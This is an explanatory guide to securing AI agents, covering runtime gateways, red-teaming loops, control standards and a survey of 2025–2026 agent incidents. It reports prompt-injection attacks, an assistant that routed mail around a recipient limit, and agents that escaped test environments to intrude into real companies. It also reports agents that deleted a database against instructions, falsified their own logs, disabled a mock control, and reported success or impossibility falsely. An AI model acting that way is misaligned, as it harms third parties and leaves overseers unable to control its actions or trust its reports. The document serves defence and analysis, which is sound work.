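In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, an agent can send each tool call to a checker the customer chooses before making the call. The checker receives the tool's name and arguments, the user's message and, where available, recent conversation and earlier tool results. It returns "allow" or "block". Microsoft says that if the checker blocks the call, the agent stops and tells the user that their message was blocked.

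This is more context than many gateways receive, but the check fails open. According to Microsoft, if the checker doesn't answer within one second, the agent proceeds as if the call had been allowed. A refund should be blocked in that case. Errico would require vendors to let customers choose to block the action when the checker doesn't answer.

A checker may also use only part of what it receives. CrowdStrike's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Collector* describes a product that examines the tool's name and arguments and ignores the conversation. The product doesn't scan what the tool returns, because Copilot Studio calls it only before the tool runs. It also cannot correct a request, for example by replacing an email recipient, because the connection only lets it allow or block the whole call.

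Where the vendor offers no such connection, Errico suggests putting the check at the customer's own tools. If a hosted agent uses the shop's refund tool, the shop can enforce its limit there. This check doesn't cover actions that stay within the vendor's product. For those, the shop has to rely on the permissions the vendor lets it set.

### Blocking what the gateway cannot check

The Hacker News describes an employee who asked an AI assistant to start a mass mailing. The company's mailing system refused because the list exceeded its limit on recipients. The assistant, which also had access to the employee's personal mailbox, offered to send the messages from there, and the employee agreed without noticing the difference. An unknown number of outsiders received email from the employee's personal account. The limit was sensible, but it applied to only one of the two routes the assistant could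 use.

The shop should therefore review every kind of action its agent could take and make sure that either a control checks the action or the agent cannot take it. For actions the gateway cannot check, this usually means blocking network routes and narrowing permissions. In the guardscope runs, the network block stopped both direct connections without any check of whether they were harmful. Such a block does not affect legitimate refunds because they have an approved route through the gateway.

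By default, agents often have far more access than they need. Ableidinger (2026) notes in *Constraining AI agents with Red Hat AI* that an agent on a laptop typically inherits all of its user's access, including to the network, files and credentials. The shop could instead let its agent connect only to the gateway and the model provider. Red Hat recommends listing permitted destinations by name, because online services often change their numeric addresses. Red Hat also plans to add OpenShell, which can set different network rules for different programs, so that allowing one program to connect somewhere doesn't allow every other program on the machine to do so.

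The payment credential should stay out of the agent's reach. OpenShell does this with the credential for the model provider, adding it to a request only after the request has left the agent's sandbox. If the gateway adds the payment credential the same way, a program that reaches the payment provider directly still cannot issue a refund.

Permissions can also deal with the five kinds of action that bypass every design except kernel-level enforcement. The shop can give the harness read access to its own program files and write access to a single working folder, remove helper services the agent doesn't use, and deny it access to the scheduler. It can also run each session in a temporary container and delete the container afterwards, which ends any program left behind. The harness can refuse requests from tool servers unless a tool needs them.

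These restrictions barely affect the shop, because a refund agent has no need to start programs or schedule jobs. A coding agent needs to do both, so its owner cannot forbid them and has a stronger reason to pay for a kernel control. If an agent runs inside another company's software, the shop may be able to restrict it only through the vendor's permission settings. If such an agent answers questions about orders, it should have read-only access to the customer records, so that it cannot change an email address even if a message leads it to try.

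## How findings pass between the three jobs

If a test shows that the shop's agent will send a refund to the wrong card, the gateway will keep allowing such refunds until someone changes its rules. Whoever makes the change needs more than a transcript of the attack. They need to know which fact should have stopped the refund and where the gateway can look it up. Findings that pass between the other jobs need similar preparation:

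| From | To | What to hand over | Usual form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attack in a test | Gateway policy | The tool call, the fact that should have stopped it and a trusted source for that fact | A rule, with examples it must refuse and allow |
| Successful attack in a test | Detection rule | The order and timing of the steps, and the log that holds each one | A search over traces |
| Refusal by the gateway | New test case | The call, the rule and its version, and what the agent had read | A task that testers can replay |
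| Telemetry | Test scope and agent inventory | The agents, tools, models and data sources in use | A list that software keeps up to date |
| Incident | Permanent regression test | The trace and the conditions beforehand | An automated test that runs after every change |

### Turning evidence into rules and tests

Tigera recommends filing two tickets for each confirmed finding, one for the agent's instructions and one for the gateway policy. Rewording the instructions is the quickest fix, but Tigera argues that it stops only one phrasing of the attack, and only until the next model update. In its example, a planted instruction causes a finance agent to transfer money without the required check. The resulting policy refuses any transfer that lacks a recorded approval, and holds the request while a person decides. The policy doesn't depend on the attack's wording, so rewording the attack doesn't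 get around it.

Tigera sells such a gateway and offers no measurements, but the reasoning is sound for any action a rule can describe. Rules still go out of date in other ways. This one names a single tool, so it would not cover a second transfer tool another team added later.

If the finding calls for a detection rule instead, its author needs to know which events to join and how close together they occur.

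Refusals are useful to testers because they show where the agent requested something the policy forbids and only the rule stopped it. The testers can repeat the task in the isolated copy, changing details that the rule doesn't check. Some of the refused requests will turn out to be legitimate, and those become test cases that the gateway must allow. In both cases, the testers should first replace customers' names and card numbers with invented ones.

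Telemetry can correct the testers' list of what the agent uses. If the traces show the agent reading a returns guide that the marketing team edits, the guide is a possible route for prompt injection and belongs in the next test. OWASP's *Inspect with AgBOM* proposes a standard form for such a list, called the agent bill of materials. It is a changing inventory of an agent's tools, models, capabilities and dependencies. Traces alone cannot complete the list, because they don't show tools that the agent has permission to use but has never called. The shop has to add those from the agent's settings.

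The team also has to add details to an incident's trace before using it as a test. Reproducing the refund for the mug in order 4431, for example, requires recreating an account whose card is only a few minutes old.

### One finding through the whole cycle

Suppose the shop's instructions tell the agent to pass a customer to an employee if the card on the account has changed since the order. In the isolated copy, the testers log in to a customer's account, replace the card and claim that a mug arrived broken. In 8 of 20 runs, they persuade the agent to refund $18 to the new card. The gateway allows these refunds because none of its rules cover which card receives the money.

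The best fix would be a payment tool that always refunds the card that paid for the order, but suppose the shop's provider doesn't offer one. The team drafts a rule instead:

```
refuse unless account.card = order.card
```

The shop's old logs don't record which card was on the account at the time of each refund, so the team can't test the rule on past refunds. Instead, the team runs the rule in shadow mode while the gateway continues to enforce the current policy.

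Over two weeks and 2,000 refunds, the draft would have refused 46. An employee checks them and finds that three came from stolen accounts and 43 from honest customers who had replaced a lost or expired card. Enforcing the draft would therefore have turned away more than 14 honest customers for each thief. But 40 of the 43 had added their new card at least a week before the refund, while all three thieves had added theirs the same day. The team replaces the draft with two lines:

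```
refuse unless account.card = order.card or account.card_age >= 7 days
hold   unless account.card = order.card
```

On the same 2,000 refunds, this version refuses the three thieves and three honest customers, and holds the other 40 for approval. That adds at most 20 reviews a week to the 300 or so that the shop already does. Because the team looked at these refunds before choosing seven days, it needs new ones to check the choice. In another week of shadow mode, the rule would have refused 2 of 1,000 refunds, both from honest customers. An employee can still help those customers, so the team accepts this and enforces the rule.

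Because shadow mode doesn't block anything, the three thieves kept their refunds. If the test had revealed a larger possible loss, the team should have held every refund to a changed card while it collected the figures. Shadow mode also can't show how the agent will react to a refusal. The agent might offer store credit instead, so the team should read the first traces after enforcement begins.

The finding also leads to a detection rule, which raises an alert when the gateway refuses refunds to new cards on several accounts, all requested from one device. The gateway has prevented those refunds, but the pattern suggests that someone has a list of stolen passwords.

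Finally, the team adds the attack to its regression tests. The test passes only if the agent requests the refund, the gateway's log shows a refusal under the new rule, and the payment system shows no refund. It fails if the money goes out, and is inconclusive if the agent never requests the refund, because the call never reaches the rule. So the team also sends the recorded tool call directly to the gateway, without using the model. Another test checks that the gateway allows a small refund to the original card, because otherwise a gateway that refused everything would pass.

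### Why a refusal is stronger evidence than a failed attack

This attack failed in 12 of 20 runs before the shop added the new rule. A single failed attack afterward would therefore be weak evidence that the rule works, because the attack would fail about 60% of the time without it. Five failures in a row would still happen about 8% of the time without the rule (0.6^5). If a new model reduced the attack's success rate to 4%, a single run would have a 96% chance of failing even without the rule.

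Tigera says that a repeat of the test should show the gateway denying the call. A refusal logged under the right rule is strong evidence that the rule works, because it would be very unlikely if the rule were missing or broken. A failed attack is weaker evidence because it could have other causes, such as a cautious reply from the model, a crashed order lookup or a mistake in the test. But the refusal covers only one call, and the agent may have another way to send the money.

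An attack may also fail because the agent isn't capable enough to carry it out. In *Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems*, Zhu and Yang (2026) attacked the very small model Qwen3-0.6B and succeeded only 0.1% of the time, but the model also completed only 10.2% of its normal tasks. The same method succeeded 41.8% of the time against the larger Qwen3-4B. A company that relied on the first result could be vulnerable after upgrading to a larger model.

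### Using recorded attacks to block new ones

Zhu and Yang also automated the transfer from testing to a runtime check. Their testing system, TrajRed, uses a language model to write attacks, runs them against an agent and compares the agent's tool calls with a sequence that would achieve the attacker's goal. If the agent completes the first three of four steps, the attack scores 0.75. TrajRed uses these scores to train the language model, so even an unsuccessful attack can help improve the next one.

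The companion system, TrajGuard, keeps summaries of the attacks that progressed furthest. It gives these summaries to a separate model, which scores every tool call before it runs and every tool result before the agent reads it. TrajGuard ends the task if the score is 0.75 or more, and only logs a warning if it is between 0.35 and 0.75. TrajGuard does a gateway's job because it can block a call before it takes effect.

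The main experiment used Qwen3-4B on AgentDojo's banking, travel, messaging and office tasks:

| Attack method | Attack success without TrajGuard | Attack success with TrajGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Six fixed attacks, on average | 12.2% | 0.1% |
| RL-Hammer (automated) | 16.6% | 0.0% |
| AdvAgent (automated) | 34.9% | 0.0% |
| TrajRed (automated) | 41.8% | 0.0% |

When there were no attacks, TrajGuard lowered the share of normal tasks the agent completed only from 54.0% to 52.7%. A conventional prompt injection detector gave weaker protection on this benchmark, reducing TrajRed's success rate to 6.4%, and it cut normal task completion to 27.8%.

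The experiment is weaker evidence that the recorded attacks made the difference, because Zhu and Yang tested each of the two checks alone but didn't test TrajGuard without its attack records. A second model that inspected every call might have done almost as well without examples. The test set also had only 141 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal, so by the 3/n rule a measured rate of zero is compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

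The tests were also limited to agents that used small models and to an attacker who could plant text in only one place and did not know how TrajGuard worked. The paper gives two figures for Qwen3-4B's normal task completion, 54.0% and 30.8%, without explaining the difference.

Zhu and Yang argue that an attack which fails partway can still reveal a risk. This is reasonable, but their score doesn't always measure that risk, because an agent can also score high by doing what the user asked. In one example, a failed attack scored 0.83 because the agent listed the channels in a messaging app and read messages in four of them. The user had asked it to find the channel with the fewest messages, which would require much the same steps.

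### OpenAI's loop for the Atlas browser

A model's developer can also use findings to change the model. In December 2025, OpenAI described doing this for Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can carry out tasks for the user. OpenAI's automated red teaming had found a new class of prompt injection, and the company responded by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

ITPro reports that the attacker in this loop is a model OpenAI trained to learn from its own successes and failures. OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent against it, prioritising the attacks that currently work. TechInformed adds that OpenAI also adjusts its monitoring and other safeguards. In the published example, a user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent followed an instruction in a planted email to send a resignation note. The updated defences flagged the attempt.

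That example shows the loop working for one finding, but not how far the overall success rate fell. OpenAI does not claim a guarantee. Its chief information security officer, quoted in Fortune, presents rapid response as a way to stay ahead of attackers, which implies that new attacks will keep arriving.

The shop can't retrain a model it rents, but it benefits from the developer's findings when it installs an update.

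### What a shared interface must carry

In the worked example, the harness, the gateway and the payment provider all had to identify the same refund. When different companies supply these parts, the shop needs a common format for recording each tool call and its outcome. The record should identify the agent and its version, the customer, the session and the step. It should also include the tool, the arguments, the decision, the rule and its version, the facts behind the decision and their sources, and the final result.

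In an example from OWASP's *Supported hooks*, part of an Agent Observability Standard, an agent's software submits a record before the agent sends a text message. The record contains the agent's identity, version and instructions, the session and step, the time, the tool and its inputs, and the model's stated reasoning. The reply can allow, deny or modify the call. A later record of the result has the same execution identifier, so investigators can match the two.

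Testers who receive an incident record also need to know that nobody has altered it. IETF's *Verifiable ACRs* (2026), a working draft from the internet standards body, proposes signed records of agent conversations and tool calls. Developers could convert the different formats that existing agents use into the draft's format.

Two projects that appeared within a week of each other in 2026, both called ACS, go further and define how a control can intervene. One, the Agent Control Standard, is now an OWASP project. It defines messages between an agent's software and a separate program, the "Guardian Agent", which decides what the agent may do. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) dates the standard's release to 27 May. Fogel's company, Pillar Security, helped found the project and sells runtime guardrails.

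*Introducing Agent Control Specification* (Crumm, 2026) announced Microsoft's project on 2 June. The project defines a file that lists which rules to check at which points, and provides a library that evaluates them. The agent's own software must then enforce the library's decision.

| | OWASP's Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | A message format | A rule file and a library to evaluate it |
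| Points where it can intervene | 16, six of them compulsory | 8 |
| Decisions | Allow, deny, modify, ask, defer | Allow, warn, deny, escalate, transform |
| History of the session | A running record that both sides can use | Whatever the agent's software sends with each request |
| Inventory of the agent | Optional, in a standard format | A list of tools in the rule file |
| Status | Version 0.1.0 | Public preview |

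These choices affect how well findings pass between the three jobs. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes a "warn" decision that lets an action proceed and records a warning, which the shop could use to run a draft rule in shadow mode. If an error occurs during evaluation, the library returns "deny", whereas Copilot Studio lets a call proceed when its checker doesn't answer. The library keeps no history, so a rule that limits refunds per order works only if the harness sends the earlier refunds every time. By default, its telemetry also leaves out prompts and tool arguments. This protects customers, but testers would also need the harness's records to rebuild a refused call.

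OWASP's Agent Control Standard is broader. A proposed text for version 0.1.0 has optional parts for traces, inventories, the origin of data and signatures. In the compulsory part, each entry in the session record includes a code computed from the previous entry, so that later tampering is detectable. But unless the shop also adopts the audit option, the code need not cover the content of the agent's requests. An investigator might then be able to confirm that the agent requested a refund, but not that the amount was $18.

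Both projects are at an early stage. The Agent Control Standard's launch announcement lists three decisions, while the proposed text has five. The standard's roadmap defers a sample Guardian Agent to version 1 and the conversion of inventories into standard formats to version 2. Contributors have written adapters for three agent products, including Claude Code and Cursor. Microsoft's project is further along as software, with libraries for four programming languages, but Microsoft warns that details may change before general release. Neither launch announcement reports how well its approach stops attacks.

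A Guardian Agent could use Microsoft's library to reach its decisions. For now, the shop should store each regression test as a tool call, the relevant facts and the expected decision, so that it can run the same tests against either interface.

### How the loop can fail

A rule can be too specific to the attack that prompted it. The shop's new rule covers refunds to recently added cards, but someone with a stolen account could ask for store credit instead. Rerunning the original attack would not reveal this gap, so the testers should see the rule and try to get money out of another person's account by any route the agent offers.

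Test results also look too good when the tests resemble the data used to build the defence. Zhu and Yang built TrajGuard's attack records from about four fifths of the possible combinations of task and attack goal, then tested TrajGuard on the rest. Nearly every task and goal in the test would therefore also have appeared in the records, paired differently. A harder test would use goals left out of the records entirely, such as sending email. A developer that trains its agent against an automated attacker likewise needs a different attacker to measure the improvement.

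The most common failure is that nobody finishes the work. If the shop files only one ticket, someone may reword the agent's instructions and close it without ever adding the gateway rule. Each ticket and each shadow run needs a named owner and a deadline. Shadow runs are easy to forget because they cause no complaints, but a rule in shadow mode only records refunds to stolen accounts and doesn't stop them.

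## What happens when one job is missing

Passing findings along works only if an organization does all three jobs. An organization short of time or money may skip one, and what it loses depends on which one it skips.

### The refund agent with two controls out of three

Suppose the shop never attacks its agent before release, but still has a gateway that holds refunds over $50 and a monitor that watches for unusual refunds. The people who wrote the rules had to guess what could go wrong, and they thought only about money. The email tool can write to any address, and the first person to find this out is a stranger who gets the agent to send them another customer's order. Both the gateway and the monitor work as configured, but neither stops the leak because the gateway has no rule on recipients and the monitor has no alert for emails. The shop also has no attack success rate, so if a month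 passes without a false refund, it can't tell whether the model is hard to persuade or nobody has tried.

Now suppose the shop tests and monitors the agent but has no gateway. The agent's standing instructions say to refund no more than $100, but only the model's compliance enforces this. The shop knows from testing that 4% of false claims produce a refund, so messages can sometimes mislead the model. Unless the payment provider has a limit too, one message could produce a $6,000 refund, and the monitor would report it only after the money had gone.

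Without runtime protection, small losses can continue for a long time. Suppose someone with stolen accounts requests three $18 refunds a day, each from a different account and within every limit, costing the shop $54 a day. A monitor that searched by device might reveal the pattern within a week, after the shop had lost $378. If the shop finds out from its quarterly accounts, it has lost nearly $5,000. The gateway's log lists the refunds, but the shop has no record of the conversations that led to them, so it can't tell honest claims from false ones and has little to base a new rule or test on.

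Published incidents fit the cases where gateways or runtime protection are missing better than the case where testing is missing. Outsiders can see a deleted database or a late disclosure, but they can rarely see that a company didn't run a test.

### Destructive actions without a limit

In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from Replit, a company whose software builds and runs applications from written requests. The agent deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, although he had told it to make no changes. It had a working connection to the live data, and no control held a destructive command for his approval. Lemkin, who described the event in public posts, discovered the loss himself when he returned to the project. The agent told him he could not restore the data, but he tried anyway and the restore worked.

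Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything. Both measures restrict what the agent can do, regardless of how it interprets its instructions.

It is unclear why the agent ran the command. The agent gave an explanation when Lemkin asked, but it had been wrong about the restore, so its explanation may be unreliable too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Sahil and colleagues saw similar errors when they gave agents email accounts, persistent memory and file access in a live laboratory. Some agents reported success when the state of the system showed that they had failed. An owner who relies on what an agent reports may therefore miss damage or give up on data that is still recoverable.

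In early 2026, software engineer Chris Boyd gave OpenClaw, a personal agent, access to his iMessage account so that it could send him a daily news digest. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife and also wrote to random contacts, according to *AI Agents Gone Rogue*, a list of incidents kept by Oso, a company that sells access-control software. The agent had permission to use the account, but no limit on recipients or the number of messages stopped it. Boyd ended the messages by changing the code himself. Oso does not explain how long that took or what caused the agent's behavior.

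A daily digest needs one recipient and one message a day. A gateway that enforced those two limits would have stopped the second message. The case for an inline limit is very clear here because the legitimate task was so narrow. Lemkin's agent, by contrast, needed to change databases for its normal work, so a useful rule would have had to distinguish the live database from a development copy.

Oso also lists an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) that involved an AI agent. AWS blamed a failure of user access control, not the agent's autonomy, but either explanation calls for similar fixes. AWS responded with compulsory peer review, which does much the same job as an approval hold, along with tighter permissions and more training.

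### Weeks or months before anyone acts

An OpenAI agent accessed the Australian Medicare portal in June 2026. The access was discovered in August, at least one month and possibly almost three months later, and the Australian government was notified in September. Even one month is far too long a delay for containment, because an agent that takes 30 actions a minute could take about 1.3 million in 30 days.

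Someone discovered the access in August, so some evidence of it had probably survived, but no alert led anyone to act in June. The dates alone don't show what the agent did in the portal, why the government heard about the access even later, or whether anyone had a legal duty to tell it sooner. The further delay matters because a government can't check its records for an intrusion it doesn't know about.

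In another case, the people affected noticed first. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* describes about 18,000 posts on a German-language wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had a timed task that involved looking things up on the web. They were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, but they used the wiki to share answers. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade, so the new posts stood out. SiliconANGLE reports that a moderator noticed them in June and began deleting them, and that the agents created backup pages.

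The researchers believe that OpenAI employees found out too, because agent activity fell sharply a day after their apparent discovery. They can't confirm this from outside. They have the public posts but not the agents' reasoning, and they don't know whether the task was part of training or testing. OpenAI presumably has records of both. An alert for posts by read-only agents on public sites would have been easy to justify, but the published evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI had one.

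### Test environments need limits and monitoring

Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing. Testers often switch off safeguards to find out what a model can do, just as the shop's testers turn off the gateway. With the safeguards off, a fault in the test environment can do more damage than the same fault in the finished product.

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran in isolated containers without direct internet access, and a security tool monitored the network. OpenAI had deliberately left out the filters, standing instructions and automatic review of actions that its commercial products have. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, includes four occasions on which its staff or tools noticed something wrong:

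| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission | Similar activity continued in June |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, and responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
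| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed evaluations on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the active evaluations and connected them to the Hugging Face intrusion the next day |

The agents reached the internet again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

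Late detection was only part of the problem. A tool raised a relevant alert two weeks before the intrusion and 22 days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the evaluations. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) rightly emphasises that OpenAI was better at detecting trouble than at responding to it. According to OpenAI's report, the leaders responsible for incidents did not realise in early July how significant the messages between agents were.

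OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under this rule, the uncertainty that let the June evaluation continue would be a reason to pause it. OpenAI is also building a way to end an evaluation automatically when nobody responds to an alert. The drawback is that false alarms will interrupt legitimate research.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI on behalf of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent over 70,000 messages and files to one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. Their remit did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, the effectiveness of its safeguards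 or the quality of its own investigation, so their report can't confirm OpenAI's account of why the earlier warnings did not lead to a shutdown.

The reviewers also had more evidence than they could read. They delegated much of the analysis of about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long, to AI agents, which made mistakes. They believe they had slightly over 90% of the activity on the main message board by the agents under review. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own tool calls, apparently as small experiments. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, the falsified records are a good reason to keep a second log that the agent can't write to.

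The two reports also differ on motive. OpenAI describes agents looking for answers to their tasks, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Both agree that many of the tasks were impossible, which gave the agents a reason to look for other ways to get a passing score.

In Google's case, a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies in May 2026 during an evaluation by Irregular, an outside testing company. This happened because a fault had left the test environment connected to the internet. Google says the model stopped in all three cases, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. Google learned of the intrusions from Irregular in late July. Nobody has explained publicly why the connections did not raise an alarm during the test.

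Irregular had also tested models from Anthropic and Meta, and attributes the incidents at all three developers to the same issue. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic's models entered two websites and the internal systems of a cybersecurity company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* adds that the prompt in Anthropic's tests said there was no internet access and set no limits on what the model could enter. Claude therefore treated the real systems as part of the exercise. Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026) reports that Meta's agents also left their test environment. Security experts told Axios they were surprised that AI developers lacked the controls to notice such events as they happened.

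The sentence about internet access described what the testers intended, not how they had configured the network. TechRadar's *When AI finds the path you didn’t know existed*, an opinion article by a manager at Forescout, makes the same distinction between a boundary in the instructions and one that the technology enforces. Forescout sells security products, but a tester can easily check the claim by trying to open an outside website from the test environment before running any agent there.

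The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, although it had deliberately connected its models to the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out whether criminals could misuse them. In 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges between 25 and 28 July 2026, AISI found 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The Institute for Security and Technology counts 17, 15 of them by Claude Mythos 5. The attempts failed, and AISI knows of no harm to anyone. It is unclear whether the agents knew that their targets were real.

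AISI published its findings on 4 August, a week after the activity ended. It discovered the problem itself, so it evidently kept and reviewed useful records. But the agents had acted over four days, and no control restricted them to the intended targets. A list of permitted destinations could have let the agents read most of the internet while preventing them from sending anything to strangers.

### The Trajectory Labs experiment

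In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, an AI safety research company, tested what agents do when a task is impossible. It asked them to find official answers to nonexistent mathematics problems, supposedly from the research organisation Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and repeatedly told them never to give up. The model's built-in protections were on. Trajectory identified the model as Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this.

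On 20 October, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrator credentials and private evaluation logs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*. Epoch noticed and set up a decoy address and a channel for the agents to message its staff. In three hours, the agents sent 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages, some of which impersonated Epoch employees. Trajectory discovered the activity when it read the transcripts, and told Epoch the next morning. At that rate, each hour before Trajectory intervened allowed about 12,000 more requests.

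The organisations agreed to continue with a local copy of the site. On 23 October, agents reached the live site again, and when Trajectory added restrictions, they found other routes. Trajectory had to anticipate each route to block it, which would have been unnecessary if the environment had allowed connections only to the local copy and the model provider.

Epoch agreed to further tests with live internet access from 26 October, and the agents sent over 65,000 more requests to the decoy. Trajectory then moved to environments with no network. In all three completed runs there, agents disabled a mock control that appeared to block their connection, but they did not reach the internet because the real isolation did not depend on that control.

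Trajectory suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini* reports that Trajectory has acknowledged it lacked Epoch's permission for the first experiment and had too few protections. It now recommends strict isolation even for tests that have nothing to do with cybersecurity. That is sensible, since the incident began as a test of persistence and nobody had asked the agents to break into anything.

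For the shop, the lesson applies most directly to tests with the gateway off. The isolated copy should be able to reach only the model provider and its simulated payment and mail services. These limits need to be enforced outside the gateway so that they still hold when it is off. Someone with authority to end the run should watch it. Before sending any false claims, the testers can have an ordinary program inside the copy try to load a harmless outside page. If the page loads or no alert appears, they should fix the environment before starting the test.

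### A vendor's count of disclosures

Some of these incidents became public within days, while others took months. Manifold Security has tried to measure the delay more widely with a ledger that, as of 30 October 2026, contained 59 publicly reported incidents that took place between July 2025 and September 2026. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24% of cases (about 14 incidents) and gave the exact model and version in only 12% (about seven).

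Manifold sells a product that detects and responds to problems with AI agents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Manifest platform from Manifold targets AI agent supply chain security gaps* (2026), so it benefits if disclosure looks slow and incomplete. That doesn't make the count wrong, but the company chose which incidents to include, where each one began and what counts as full disclosure.

The length of a disclosure delay can depend heavily on the starting date. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, 10 days after the intrusion into Hugging Face began but 56 days after an internal team saw agents reaching the internet in May. Better monitoring would shorten only the part of the delay when nobody knew about the problem. The rest is time in which a company knew and was investigating the problem, fixing it or deciding what to publish.

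The true median is probably longer than 70 days. An incident from August 2026 could enter the ledger only if its owner disclosed it by the end of October, so recent incidents with long delays are missing. Incidents that companies never disclose are missing too, and no one knows how many there are.

Other vendors report quite different totals. PointGuard AI had counted nearly 80 significant AI security incidents across 2025 and 2026 when it announced its tracker. *AI Agent Security Weekly Issue 19* (mrdecentralize, 2026) reports that the security company Cyera reviewed 7,200 public incidents and found 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker. The newsletter concludes that most damage by agents involves no attacker, but the count of 188 cannot support this without the number of cases that did involve one. All these totals depend on how incidents are defined, so none is a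 sound basis for estimating how often agents cause harm.

### What incidents can prove

A single well-documented incident can disprove a claim that something won't happen. Lemkin's deleted database shows that telling an agent to make no changes doesn't always prevent them. The intrusion at Hugging Face shows that a test environment can be unsafe even without a direct internet connection. An owner can't estimate from either case how likely a similar failure is, because nobody has counted the agents that received the same instruction and obeyed it.

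The lack of a comparison group also makes it difficult to judge which control matters most. Suppose that 40 of 59 incidents involved agents without a gateway. If two thirds of all agents lack a gateway, this is weak evidence for buying one, because about 39 of the 59 would lack one even if gateways made no difference. A record of failures can't provide the comparison, since incidents that a gateway prevents rarely become news.

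Most of these incidents also had several causes. OpenAI attributes its agents' behaviour to a combination of impossible tasks, persistence over long periods and messages from other agents. Other possible causes include the safeguards OpenAI had switched off, the route out of the test environment and the decision on 27 June to let the evaluation continue. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the intrusion, so assigning each a percentage of the blame makes little sense.

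Experts disagree about whether to emphasise human decisions or the agents' behaviour. Mitchell, interviewed by Scientific American, objects that describing an AI as "going rogue" can obscure the human decisions that made an incident possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, notes that agents at several developers repeatedly chose unauthorised routes, and he suspects that the tendency is hard to remove. The two views are compatible, because people left the routes open and the agents used them.

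Hobbhahn's argument that the problem is widespread because it occurred at several developers is somewhat weaker than it looks. The incidents at Google, Anthropic and Meta involved the same testing company and, according to Irregular, the same fault, so they are not three independent failures of containment. The cases at OpenAI, AISI and Trajectory Labs are better evidence because they came from different environments. But OpenAI and Trajectory gave agents impossible tasks, and AISI and OpenAI asked agents to attack something. An agent that issues refunds is given neither kind of task, so these cases are weak evidence of how often it would look for a way around its limits.

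It is hard to learn from an incident what another control would have done. OpenAI tried to find out by replaying recorded activity, and says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion at Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its methods after it knew what to look for, and no outsider has checked the result. Someone would also have had to act on the alert. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion and did not stop it.

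OpenAI's other experiment is more informative because the agents could behave differently. OpenAI ran similar evaluations with the harness and standing instructions of its commercial coding product, and in some cases the agents' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure fell to less than 1% of its earlier level. OpenAI calls these results preliminary. Because both the harness and the instructions changed, the experiment can't separate their effects. To find out which control would have prevented an incident, an owner could recreate the conditions in a sealed environment and change one control at a time, repeating each test enough times to distinguish an effect from chance.

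## Duplicated controls and unclear ownership

After an incident, a company often adds another control. The shop might buy a second guardrail classifier to run behind the first, then switch on a third that comes free with its model. Each one will block some honest customers, and all three may miss the same attacks.

### What extra classifiers add

Suppose each of three classifiers wrongly flags 1% of honest tool calls and misses 10% of malicious ones, and any one of them can block a call. If their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%, of honest calls. Out of 10,000 honest calls, they block 297, while a single classifier would block 100. In return, a malicious call succeeds only if all three miss it, which happens 0.1% of the time.

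The shop could also block a call only when several classifiers agree:

| Arrangement | Honest calls blocked | Malicious calls missed |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 1% | 10% |
| Three, any one can block | 2.97% | 0.1% |
| Three, two must agree | 0.03% | 2.8% |
| Three, all must agree | 0.0001% | 27.1% |

If two of the three classifiers must agree, the shop does better on both counts than with a single classifier. But every figure for three classifiers depends on their errors being independent, and classifiers trained on similar data tend to miss the same attacks.

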